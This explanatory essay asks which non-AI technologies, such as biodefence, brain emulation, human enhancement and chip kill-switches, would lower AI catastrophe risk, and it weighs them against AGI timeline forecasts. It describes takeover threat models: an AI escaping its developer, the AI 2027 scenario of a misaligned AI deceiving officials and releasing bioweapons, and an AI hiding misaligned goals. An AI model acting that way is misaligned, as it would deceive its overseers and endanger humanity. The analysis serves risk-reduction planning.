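# Which technologies other than AI would lower or raise the risk of an AI catastrophe if they came sooner

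## What does it mean to speed up another technology as protection against AI?

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protection comes first. Its supporters have applied it to engineered viruses, nanotechnology and fossil fuels. Some researchers, funders and company founders now apply it to AI. Many of their proposals involve technologies other than AI, including vaccines, air filters, cryptography, software with mathematical proofs of correctness, space settlements, ways of raising human intelligence, and computer models of individual human brains. They argue that each of these technologies would make an AI catastrophe less likely or less complete if the technology arrived in time.

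### The catastrophe these technologies would guard against

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI gains lasting control over humanity, whether or not it kills people. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of it.

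*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) collects the standard reasons to expect a very capable system to have bad goals, several of them from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system can be extremely intelligent and pursue almost any goal. Trivial goals, such as counting the digits of pi, are much easier to write into a program than valuable ones, such as human flourishing. Nearly every goal also gives a system reason to gather resources, so a machine with no ill will could still cover the Earth with mines and power plants until nothing could live there. Competition makes this worse. To make a superintelligence safe, its builders must work out how to give it the right goals as well as how to build it, so a competitor who skips the first problem may finish sooner.

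A takeover would probably go through several stages. A system that starts on its developer's servers would need access to computers the developer does not control, which it might get by hacking or by persuading an employee to help. It would also need money, computing power, and people or machines to do physical work. Finally, it would need a means of force, or a way to make force unnecessary. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, names three methods: the AI hacks our computers, creates a "super-plague", or persuades people to trust it or to distrust each other. Much of the recent interest in protective technology goes back to Buterin.

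Estimates of the danger are guesses, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Experts in a 2014 survey gave human-level AI, on average, an 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. In a later survey, the median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from misaligned AI at about 10% for this century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* could still dismiss the systems of 2022, such as GPT-3, as too weak to plan and act on the necessary scale, but that reassurance no longer holds. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow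 it enough for the world to prepare. Other technologies could help with that preparation.

### From Bostrom's paper to defensive acceleration

The term "differential technological development" comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002). Bostrom argued that bans get broken. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is still mostly effective if a few people break it, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating "nanobots", microscopic machines that build copies of themselves, could wipe out humanity. People can, however, influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to arrive before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots to arrive before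 nanobots.

He may have given bans too little credit. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares them to the locks on a house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, found no ban in history that had held completely, but several that have held reasonably well, including the 1977 convention against using weather modification as a weapon and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Bans tend to work where the equipment is large and visible, or where few people want the technology. American controls on exporting encryption failed in the 1990s because code crosses borders easily. AI is a mixed case because the strongest systems need enormous data centres, but nearly everybody wants what they produce.

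Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that a superintelligence that arrived before advanced nanotechnology could help design defences against nanobots. Nanotechnology that arrived first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen doubts that many people would now count work on superintelligence as protective. He also notes that Bostrom's argument has a gap, because if superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, its early arrival would increase the danger from nanobots.

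The 2014 book used this reasoning to propose an order in which technologies should arrive. The order depends on a distinction between "state risks", such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as the world stays vulnerable to them, and "step risks", which come with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence adds to the state risks, but it can reduce the step risk if people use the extra time to prepare. A technology that helps people prepare for the transition is therefore worth having beforehand, even if it doesn't reduce state risks.

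Bostrom also described technology couplings. Two technologies are coupled when work on one tends strongly to lead to the other, either because one is a necessary precursor or because the other is an obvious next application. His main example was brain emulation, running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer. Research on emulation would produce a partial understanding of the brain long before a working emulation, and engineers could use that understanding to build "neuromorphic" AI, which is loosely modelled on the brain. Speeding up emulation could therefore also bring on neuromorphic AI, even though emulation itself might seem a safe route to very capable minds because those minds would be human. Eth, in a 2017 paper on probes for recording brain activity, reports that Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI the least safe kind, because it would be messier than AI designed from the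 ground up. Nobody can speed up emulation alone, so anyone deciding whether to do so has to weigh the risks of neuromorphic AI as well.

In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors recast the idea for people who fund and regulate research. As Sandberg reports, they propose to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". They distinguish three kinds of interaction. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks did for nuclear weapons from the 1960s. (The American military resented the locks and may have set the codes to a row of zeros, which Sandberg takes as a warning about adding safety late.) A defensive technology, like a seat belt, reduces the damage without changing the dangerous technology. A substitute, like solar power in place of coal, provides the same benefit with less risk. In this scheme, research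 on giving AI the right goals is a safety technology, and air filtration is a defensive one.

Sandberg uses imaginary but persuasive examples to show why timing matters. Nothing about vaccines required people to invent them after long sea voyages began, and if vaccines had come earlier, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed European contact.

Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, adds the political condition that saving the world should not depend on giving a small group extreme power and hoping they use it well. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) replies to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that praised faster technology of all kinds. Buterin shares the enthusiasm, but argues that direction matters as well as speed and that the pursuit of profit will not by itself lead to the right technologies. The "d" also stands for decentralisation,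 democracy and "differential". He prefers tools that let people protect themselves. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so, he thinks, allowed an unusually loose and democratic state.

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical, biological, cyber and "info" defence. In cyber defence, reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, as when a thief breaks into a digital wallet, whereas in info defence they may disagree, as with a misleading political post. Defensive work has attracted some funding. A windfall of a joke cryptocurrency in 2021 paid for Balvi, a fund that supports open-source vaccines, air-quality monitoring and research on germ-killing ultraviolet light. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a programme for founders of defensive companies that included twelve weeks of living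 expenses and an option for the organisers to invest $250,000.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. Building good defences is a fine plan for a world with fifty years to spare, they told him, but AGI may be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. His 2025 essay largely grants the point. It proposes legal liability for harm done with AI, extending perhaps to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, and a way of cutting the world's AI computing power in an emergency. He regards both as stopgaps, because a laptop can do what needed a supercomputer about five years earlier. The pause buys time, and the defences are what the time is for. (Whether they could hold against the kind of opponent that *AI 2027* describes is a matter on which Buterin and its authors disagree.)

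### How another technology could help, and how it could do harm

The most direct way another technology can help is by removing a means of attack. Buterin pairs each of his three takeover methods with a defence. For the plague it is biodefence, meaning equipment and methods that prevent, detect or limit outbreaks. If most buildings had good air filters, an engineered virus would spread slowly or die out. A hostile AI would then have to use another method, so the value of the filters depends on how many other methods remain and how easy they are.

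Other technologies would help only after an attack had succeeded, by letting some people survive it. Nielsen suggests self-sustaining colonies in space, which he says would be beyond the reach of some destructive technologies, but not all. Buterin likes colonies as insurance against disasters in general, but warns that, with superintelligence, "even Mars may not be safe". A colony protects its people from a virus or a war because neither follows them there, but it may not protect them from an AI, which might follow them.

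Human enhancement means raising people's cognitive ability by genetic, medical or electronic means. Smarter people might work out how to make AI safe before anyone builds dangerous AI. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* describes enhancing people first as perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence.

A fourth possibility is that the other technology replaces AI as a source of progress. Much of the pressure to build stronger AI comes from people wanting what it could produce, such as new medicines. If emulated human researchers could deliver those, governments would have less reason to take risks with AI, just as cheap solar power gives them less reason to burn coal.

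Finally, a technology can give people more time to respond. Buterin proposes putting a small trusted component in every industrial AI chip as an emergency brake. The chip would keep running only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured user. The signatories could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two by withholding their signatures.

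Projects that could protect against AI often could also cause harm. One risk is spillover, in which knowledge or equipment from one field speeds up AI or arms it. The textbook case is brain emulation research leading to neuromorphic AI. New weapons are another risk. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nanotechnology would greatly help with "uploading", which is brain emulation with the aim of transferring the person, but someone would also need nanotechnology to build the nanobot weapons he described.

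A protective technology can also intensify a race. Nielsen's example is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation, and that it might provoke the Soviet Union into acting rashly. Similarly, a country that believed it was well defended against rogue AI could feel free to build AI faster.

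The last danger is that AI becomes harder to shut down. Buterin values blockchains because they let people hold and send money without any bank or government being able to stop them. An AI that had escaped its developer could use the same networks to pay for computing power, and no one could freeze its account.

### Can anyone tell in advance which technologies protect?

This strategy assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones before they exist, and the record is discouraging. When Hiram Maxim was asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered, "No, it will make war impossible." In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces can avoid reflecting radar. Military censors saw no use in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers translated his book and used it to build the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who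 tells both stories, asks what hope anyone else has if Cold War censors could not recognise stealth technology when they read about it.

Many technologies serve both attack and defence, however well people foresee their effects. Besides the missile shield, Nielsen gives four examples. The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack deters war but also threatens devastation. Brain-computer interfaces might put people on a more equal footing with AI, or give companies and governments direct access to people's minds. Well-informed people have told Nielsen that these interfaces are "obviously" defensive, and others have told him that they are obviously the opposite. Geoengineering might relieve climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even vaccines, which look safest, could help a state that meant to release a disease, because it would want to vaccinate its own population first.

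Calculation does not settle such disputes. Two attempts to work out the best date for superintelligence reached opposite conclusions because they used different values for two or three inputs that nobody knows how to measure. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, took its figures from participants at a 2008 conference, whose median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. It spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would end those risks, so each year sooner that it arrives removes about 0.16 points. If twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, each year of research lost adds about 0.125 points, which makes building it sooner slightly safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes a similar calculation but assumes that a superintelligence built in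 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and that each year of research removes a full point. Natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change add only a few thousandths of a point a year, so delay is much safer unless technologies such as synthetic biology turn out to be very dangerous. Open Philanthropy reasonably concluded that its ability to predict such effects was "highly limited".

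Markets can't be left to decide which technologies to speed up as protection against AI, as Nielsen (2023) explains in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. Markets supply safety well when the danger to customers is immediate and obvious. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, for example, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do badly when the harm is delayed, hard to measure, or falls on everyone. All three are true of AI takeover, so somebody has to decide what to fund. Nielsen observed that Buterin had left open what changes to the market would make it supply this kind of safety. Buterin's later answer includes liability and new ways to divide money among projects that benefit everyone but earn nothing.

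Nielsen, who does not claim to have solved the classification problem, advises caution in calling a technology "protective". He recommends regularly re-evaluating technologies given that label and seeking judgments from independent people of different backgrounds, perhaps with the help of prediction markets. This is sensible advice for a funder who can change course, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to start a thirty-year project, who may learn that the technology isn't protective only after the money is spent.

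Sandberg is more hopeful. People often predict badly, but he thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves by small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell from the energies involved that it would be more destructive than any other weapon. Sandberg also argues that a helpful project needs only one of many possible backers to judge it correctly, just as a harmful one needs only one to misjudge it. But this argument favors a supposedly protective technology only if we assume it is helpful. If it is in fact harmful, one mistaken backer is enough for it to go ahead.

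Sandberg borrows three more useful conditions from earlier work on when technology can fix a social problem. The technology should act directly on the cause of the harm, people should be able to agree on whether it has worked, and it should improve on something that already exists. His clearest example of a protective technology in progress is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and air filtration seems to meet all three conditions about as well. As Sandberg says, human enhancement fails the second condition because people disagree about whether it is good at all. Space settlements and brain emulation fail the third because both depend on tools that nobody has built yet.

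## Which technologies would arrive too late to matter?

A technology can protect people from misaligned AI only if it is ready before the AI is. Its lead time, the years from when people start speeding it up to when it has an effect at scale, therefore matters as much as how well it works. Whether ten or thirty years is too long depends on when AGI arrives, and forecasters' estimates of that differ by decades.

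### When forecasters expect AGI

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Two of the forecasters moved their medians earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update changed little. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

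In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the expected dates for advanced AI much earlier. The forecasters all expect that a company will probably have AI researchers that outperform the best human team in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a slightly higher bar than AGI. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Under even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The forecasters published in a hurry and say there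 may be errors in the modelling. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of hundreds of people, are in the middle. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its forecasters in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, each two years later than they had said a year before. Their definition of AGI is awkward because it requires robotic skills, which are lagging, but not the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

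The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts between 20 April and 11 May. It asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting political events, said 2047.

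The people with the later dates have lately forecast AI less accurately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months took six to eighteen. The expert panel's members also underestimated progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. METR measured a model at just over three hours while the survey was still open.

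This is a good reason to discount the 2050 median, though I would not be right to call it worthless.

The forecasters' errors were mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. As Todd points out, most of them correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. The panel defines AGI in terms of the ability to do nearly every office job.

### How a technology can lose its purpose

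The simplest way for a technology to be too late is to arrive after AGI. Reprogenetics, a form of human enhancement that works on the genes of future children, can't help until those children grow up. Its advocate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, concedes that it is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. Brain emulation is probably further off. Max Schons, who has estimated its costs, puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s on an optimistic budget, and says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. That is about when AGI would arrive on the expert panel's median date, but more than a decade after AGI on any of the other forecasts.

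Developing a technology early can also matter little because AGI would build it anyway. If AGI arrives, stays under control and does decades of research in a year, work done beforehand saves only the time AGI would have needed to redo it. A 2026 memo on brain emulation estimates that emulating a human might take about a year with AGI's help, since growing neurons, testing on mice and scanning a brain take months however capable the AGI is. It estimates that everything the field could do before AGI would shorten that year by between two weeks and three months. Early work keeps its value if AGI couldn't speed it up, as with running slow experiments and putting equipment in place. The objection is weaker against technologies meant to protect people while AGI is still arriving, such as air filters, which have to be in a building before a virus gets there.

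Finally, AI might do the technology's job better. Much of the case for enhanced or emulated people is that they could solve hard intellectual problems, and in the autumn of 2026 AI solved many. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results at once in October, and that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture bears on how often prime numbers occur. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

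Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the argument.

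Nobody needs to breed or upload a genius to do this kind of work any more. But the proof also shows why the result may not carry over to AI safety. People can rely on it without trusting Claude, because a machine can check it. They don't yet understand it: Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. (A mathematician working without AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had meanwhile drafted a rival proof of 900 pages, which others are still checking.)

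No such checker exists for alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains that a capable misaligned AI might notice that its goals were wrong and hide this until it no longer needed to. So even an AI that is a far better researcher than any human could be untrustworthy on whether AI is safe. Williams adds that skill at mathematics and programming may not extend to less abstract work, though nobody knows. Enhanced or emulated people are mostly no longer needed to solve problems with checkable answers, but they could still help judge work that no machine can check.

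### How much is an earlier arrival worth?

Suppose a technology would end the danger completely. It will arrive T years from now, and extra money would bring it forward by D years, to year T − D. The money changes the outcome only if catastrophic AI arrives between those two dates. Otherwise, the technology is either too late even with the money or in time without it.

The hazard rate, h, is the chance that the AI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. If h stays constant, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)^t. The gain from the extra money is the difference between the chances of reaching the two dates:

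gain = (1 − h)^(T − D) − (1 − h)^T

Benson-Tilsen uses the example of saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50. With a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of reaching year 40 is 12.9% and the chance of reaching year 50 is 7.7%, so the gain is about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, the chances are 1.5% and 0.5%, and the gain is about 1 point. If a technology is only ten years away, bringing it forward by two years at the same 10% rate raises the chance that it arrives in time from 34.9% to 43.0%, a gain of about 8 points. That is about eight times the gain from saving ten years on the longer project, because the world is much more likely to reach year 8 than year 40.

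A 10% hazard rate, which Benson-Tilsen calls "extremely aggressive", is close to what the Metaculus forecast implied in February. The expert panel's answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, or about 2% a year. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies between 30% and 60% a year, at least for the first year, and the table uses 45%.

| Hazard rate | Forecast it roughly matches | Gain from year 40 instead of 50 | Gain from year 8 instead of 10 | Gain from year 2 instead of 3 |
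|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 8.2 points | 3.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 5% | none of the above | 5.2 points | 6.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 10% | Metaculus, February 2026 | 1.0 point | 8.2 points | 8.1 points |
| 45% | Lifland and colleagues | almost zero | 0.6 points | 13.6 points |

Speeding up a project modestly helps most when the hazard rate is about 1/T, where T is the project's length in years. That is 2% a year for a fifty-year project and 10% a year for a ten-year one. People who expect AGI late therefore have the most reason to fund technologies that take a long time to develop. Someone who accepts the November forecast should focus almost entirely on technologies that can be ready within two or three years.

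All these figures are upper bounds, because they are calculated as if every AGI would cause a catastrophe and the technology would always prevent it. If AGI had a 50% chance of being catastrophic and the technology would stop one catastrophe in five, the gain of 8 points would shrink to 0.8. The reduction is probably largest for human enhancement, because the enhanced people would still have to find a way to stop an AI.

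### What if governments halt AI first?

The same reasoning applies on a scale of months if governments impose a moratorium (an enforced halt to developing more powerful AI) that might collapse. The memo on brain emulation concentrates on this case because its author thinks that, without a halt, AI would surpass emulations before they could matter.

Let h now be the chance that the moratorium collapses in a given month. Emulation takes 12 months to build, and early funding of $100 million shortens that by 0.3 months. For such a small saving, the chance that emulations arrive before the moratorium collapses rises by approximately 0.3 × h × e^(−12h), where the last factor is the chance that the moratorium survives the twelve months. The gain is small if the moratorium is very stable, because emulations would arrive in time anyway, and also if it is very unstable, because it would collapse long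 before they were ready. The gain is largest at h = 1/12, when the moratorium lasts twelve months on average, but is still only 0.3/(12e), or about 0.9%. With a monthly hazard of 1% or 30%, it is about 0.25%. The memo's final estimate is 0.3%.

The author then multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance of a moratorium if they are, and a 10-percentage-point fall in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive before the moratorium collapses. The product is 0.03 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $100 million, so a billion dollars spent at that rate would lower the risk by 0.3 basis points, or 3 in 100,000.

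Each factor in this product is a guess, but some could change the result more than others. A better-timed moratorium could at most triple it. The chance of a moratorium looks reasonable, since Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project gives its own proposal for a deal between the United States and China, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. Using the ends of that range would halve or double the result. The 10% for usefulness is much more open to dispute. Someone who thought emulated people were very likely to make the world safer could raise it to 80%, which would raise the result to 2.4 basis points per billion.

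The time saved matters just as much, and it is hard to increase. If AGI is three years away, $100 million is half of all the money the field will spend by then, but the whole field saves only half a month. If AGI is twenty years away, the field saves three months, but the $100 million is only 3% of the spending. Either way, the grant saves only around 0.1 to 0.3 months. To save three months, it would have to achieve what the author expects from the entire field in twenty years. The estimate is low mainly because AGI would redo most of the early work, so a technology without that problem could do far better under the same moratorium.

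### The case for slow technologies

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive strengthens the case for speeding up slow technologies. Suppose someone gives even odds to annual hazard rates of 2% and 45%, where the hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Bringing a fifty-year project forward by ten years then raises the chance that it finishes before AGI by about 4 percentage points, nearly all of it from the possibility that AGI is far off. Averaging the two rates to 23.5% first would wrongly put the gain near zero. Someone who thinks the 45% rate is nine times as likely as the 2% rate should still count a gain of 0.8 points, before discounting for the chances that AGI is harmless or the technology fails.

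Benson-Tilsen argues that people should keep this kind of open mind, and that more than 80% confidence in AGI within 15 years makes little sense. He thinks current systems got most of their abilities by absorbing what people had already written. They still need far more examples than people do to learn, and they are worse than people are at producing good new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up AI research only modestly, because writing code was never what limited the most important research.

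The events of 2026 count against the second argument in particular. METR's estimate concerns the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, and faster coding alone would not double that pace if something other than coding were holding back the important research. The AI Futures Project also cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running, on tasks with checkable answers. The first argument has held up better. Claude had no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate, and Tao had said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. But Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains such ideas. Near-certainty of AGI within 15 years does not look defensible, but an 80% chance now does, which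 it might not have a year ago.

Neglect is another reason to fund slow technologies. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th to work on AI regulation or the third to work on speeding up human enhancement. Funders who each reason correctly that AGI is coming soon may all avoid the same field and leave it with less money than any of them would want. Early funding can also be more effective per dollar. In the emulation memo, a $10 million grant reduces risk by 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, thirty times the rate for a $1 billion grant, partly because so small a field could not quickly use the larger sum to hire people and build laboratories. But a field can also be neglected because others rightly judged it not worth funding, and even a cheap project is wasted money if it finishes after the catastrophe.

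Benson-Tilsen also says that if AGI is five years away there are few ways to win, so effort is better spent on futures where it can succeed. That conclusion depends on whether any quick defence works. If one does, it is worth more on short timelines than any slow technology is on long ones, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

His best argument is that campaigners who want to halt AI need a plan for using the pause. If nobody uses the time to make the world safer, the danger is the same when the pause ends. If there is only one long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. His solution is smarter people, because he thinks alignment is held up by a shortage of insight rather than money.

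The AI Futures Project proposes a different way to end the pause. Its plan for the delay to 2040, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would hold AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade of research by humans alone probably would not be enough to solve alignment. He thinks a billion AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed could plausibly do it in a few years, if they are themselves aligned. That is a big condition, and people who do not depend on AI for their judgment would be most valuable in ensuring that it is met. Reprogenetics could hardly supply them in time, since a child born in 2028 would be twelve when the pause was due to end. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved in 2040, in which case the child might grow up in time to help.

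## Would better defences against pandemics protect people from a hostile AI?

Biodefence is one of the few proposals that could be ready within two or three years. Factories already make masks and air filters, so most of the work is buying, testing and distributing them. Even a government that expected AGI very soon would have time to start. How much protection against AI it would get for its money depends on how an AI would use disease and what else the AI could do.

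### Why takeover scenarios so often involve disease

The best-known example is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. An American company, OpenBrain, has evidence that its newest AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American government officials, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

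Nobody dies at that point. Agent-5 spends 2028 directing the building of robot factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 it and its Chinese rival agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 the remaining humans are getting in the way of the factories, so Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. These spread quietly and infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines.

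Disease suits such a plan because it spreads by itself. An attacker with a new poison would have to deliver it to every victim, whereas a contagious pathogen needs to reach only a few cities. Disease also leaves power plants and data centres standing, and an AI can't catch it. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that an AI might also use the threat of a plague to stop people from shutting it down, or gamble on an attack that killed only part of humanity, expecting to kill the survivors later.

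*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) describes a study by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if all 12,000 or so warheads were used, but that disease was a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly.

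The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves. The AI would have to reach them some other way, as it does with drones in *AI 2027*. It would also need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep itself running after society collapsed. Biodefence would help most against extinction once communities isolate, since masks and clean air would help more of them hold out.

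### How much does AI help people make biological weapons?

Better defences would also protect against people who use AI to make biological weapons. Experts at a workshop warned that general-purpose chatbots could give more people the necessary knowledge, and that specialised biological design tools could let skilled people do more than they can now (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

The evidence on whether chatbots help people develop biological weapons is mixed. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models could already guide a motivated user. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Atlantic Council, 2026) cites controlled trials in which AI helped people with modest scientific backgrounds. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a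 randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

These findings are compatible if AI is better at giving advice than at making up for a lack of hands-on experience. The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but with 153 participants it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it did not test experienced biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on preventing such attacks, said in August 2026 that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

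The result also matters for takeover because, until robots can do fiddly laboratory work, a hostile AI has to hire, trick or persuade people to do it. If the AI's instructions don't make novices competent, it would have to recruit skilled people, who are scarcer and more likely to realise what they are making.

### How long would people have to hold out?

Snyder-Beattie's plan has four parts: protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and vaccines and drugs. The first three are meant to keep society running until the vaccines and drugs are ready. His team thinks the plan could at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes, and he set a target of about two and a half years for a crash programme.

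Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report, estimate how long the defences would have to last. They imagine a new airborne disease whose cases double every 3.43 days, as Covid cases did in Hubei province after China locked down Wuhan. They count about 16 million vital workers in the United States, the people who keep power, water, food and hospitals going. Starting from one infected worker, the disease reaches half of them on day 79:

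3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days

Even on the optimistic assumption that drug companies meet an international goal of developing vaccines in 100 days, it would take 130 days from detection for everyone to have one. That leaves a gap of at least seven weeks, and an attack could make it longer. If an attack infected a thousand workers at the start, the epidemic would skip ten doublings and reach half the workforce around day 45, leaving a gap of about twelve weeks.

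The calculation assumes that the government acts at once and everyone obeys. It also ignores that an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, which would delay the halfway point a little.

### Respirators

Elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters, are probably the cheapest way to fill the gap. A mask's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means 1% of particles get through. Some models also filter the air the wearer breathes out. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one of these models with a factor of 100, the healthy person's exposure falls 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop any disease that spreads from person to person, because there is a physical limit to how much aerosol people breathe out.

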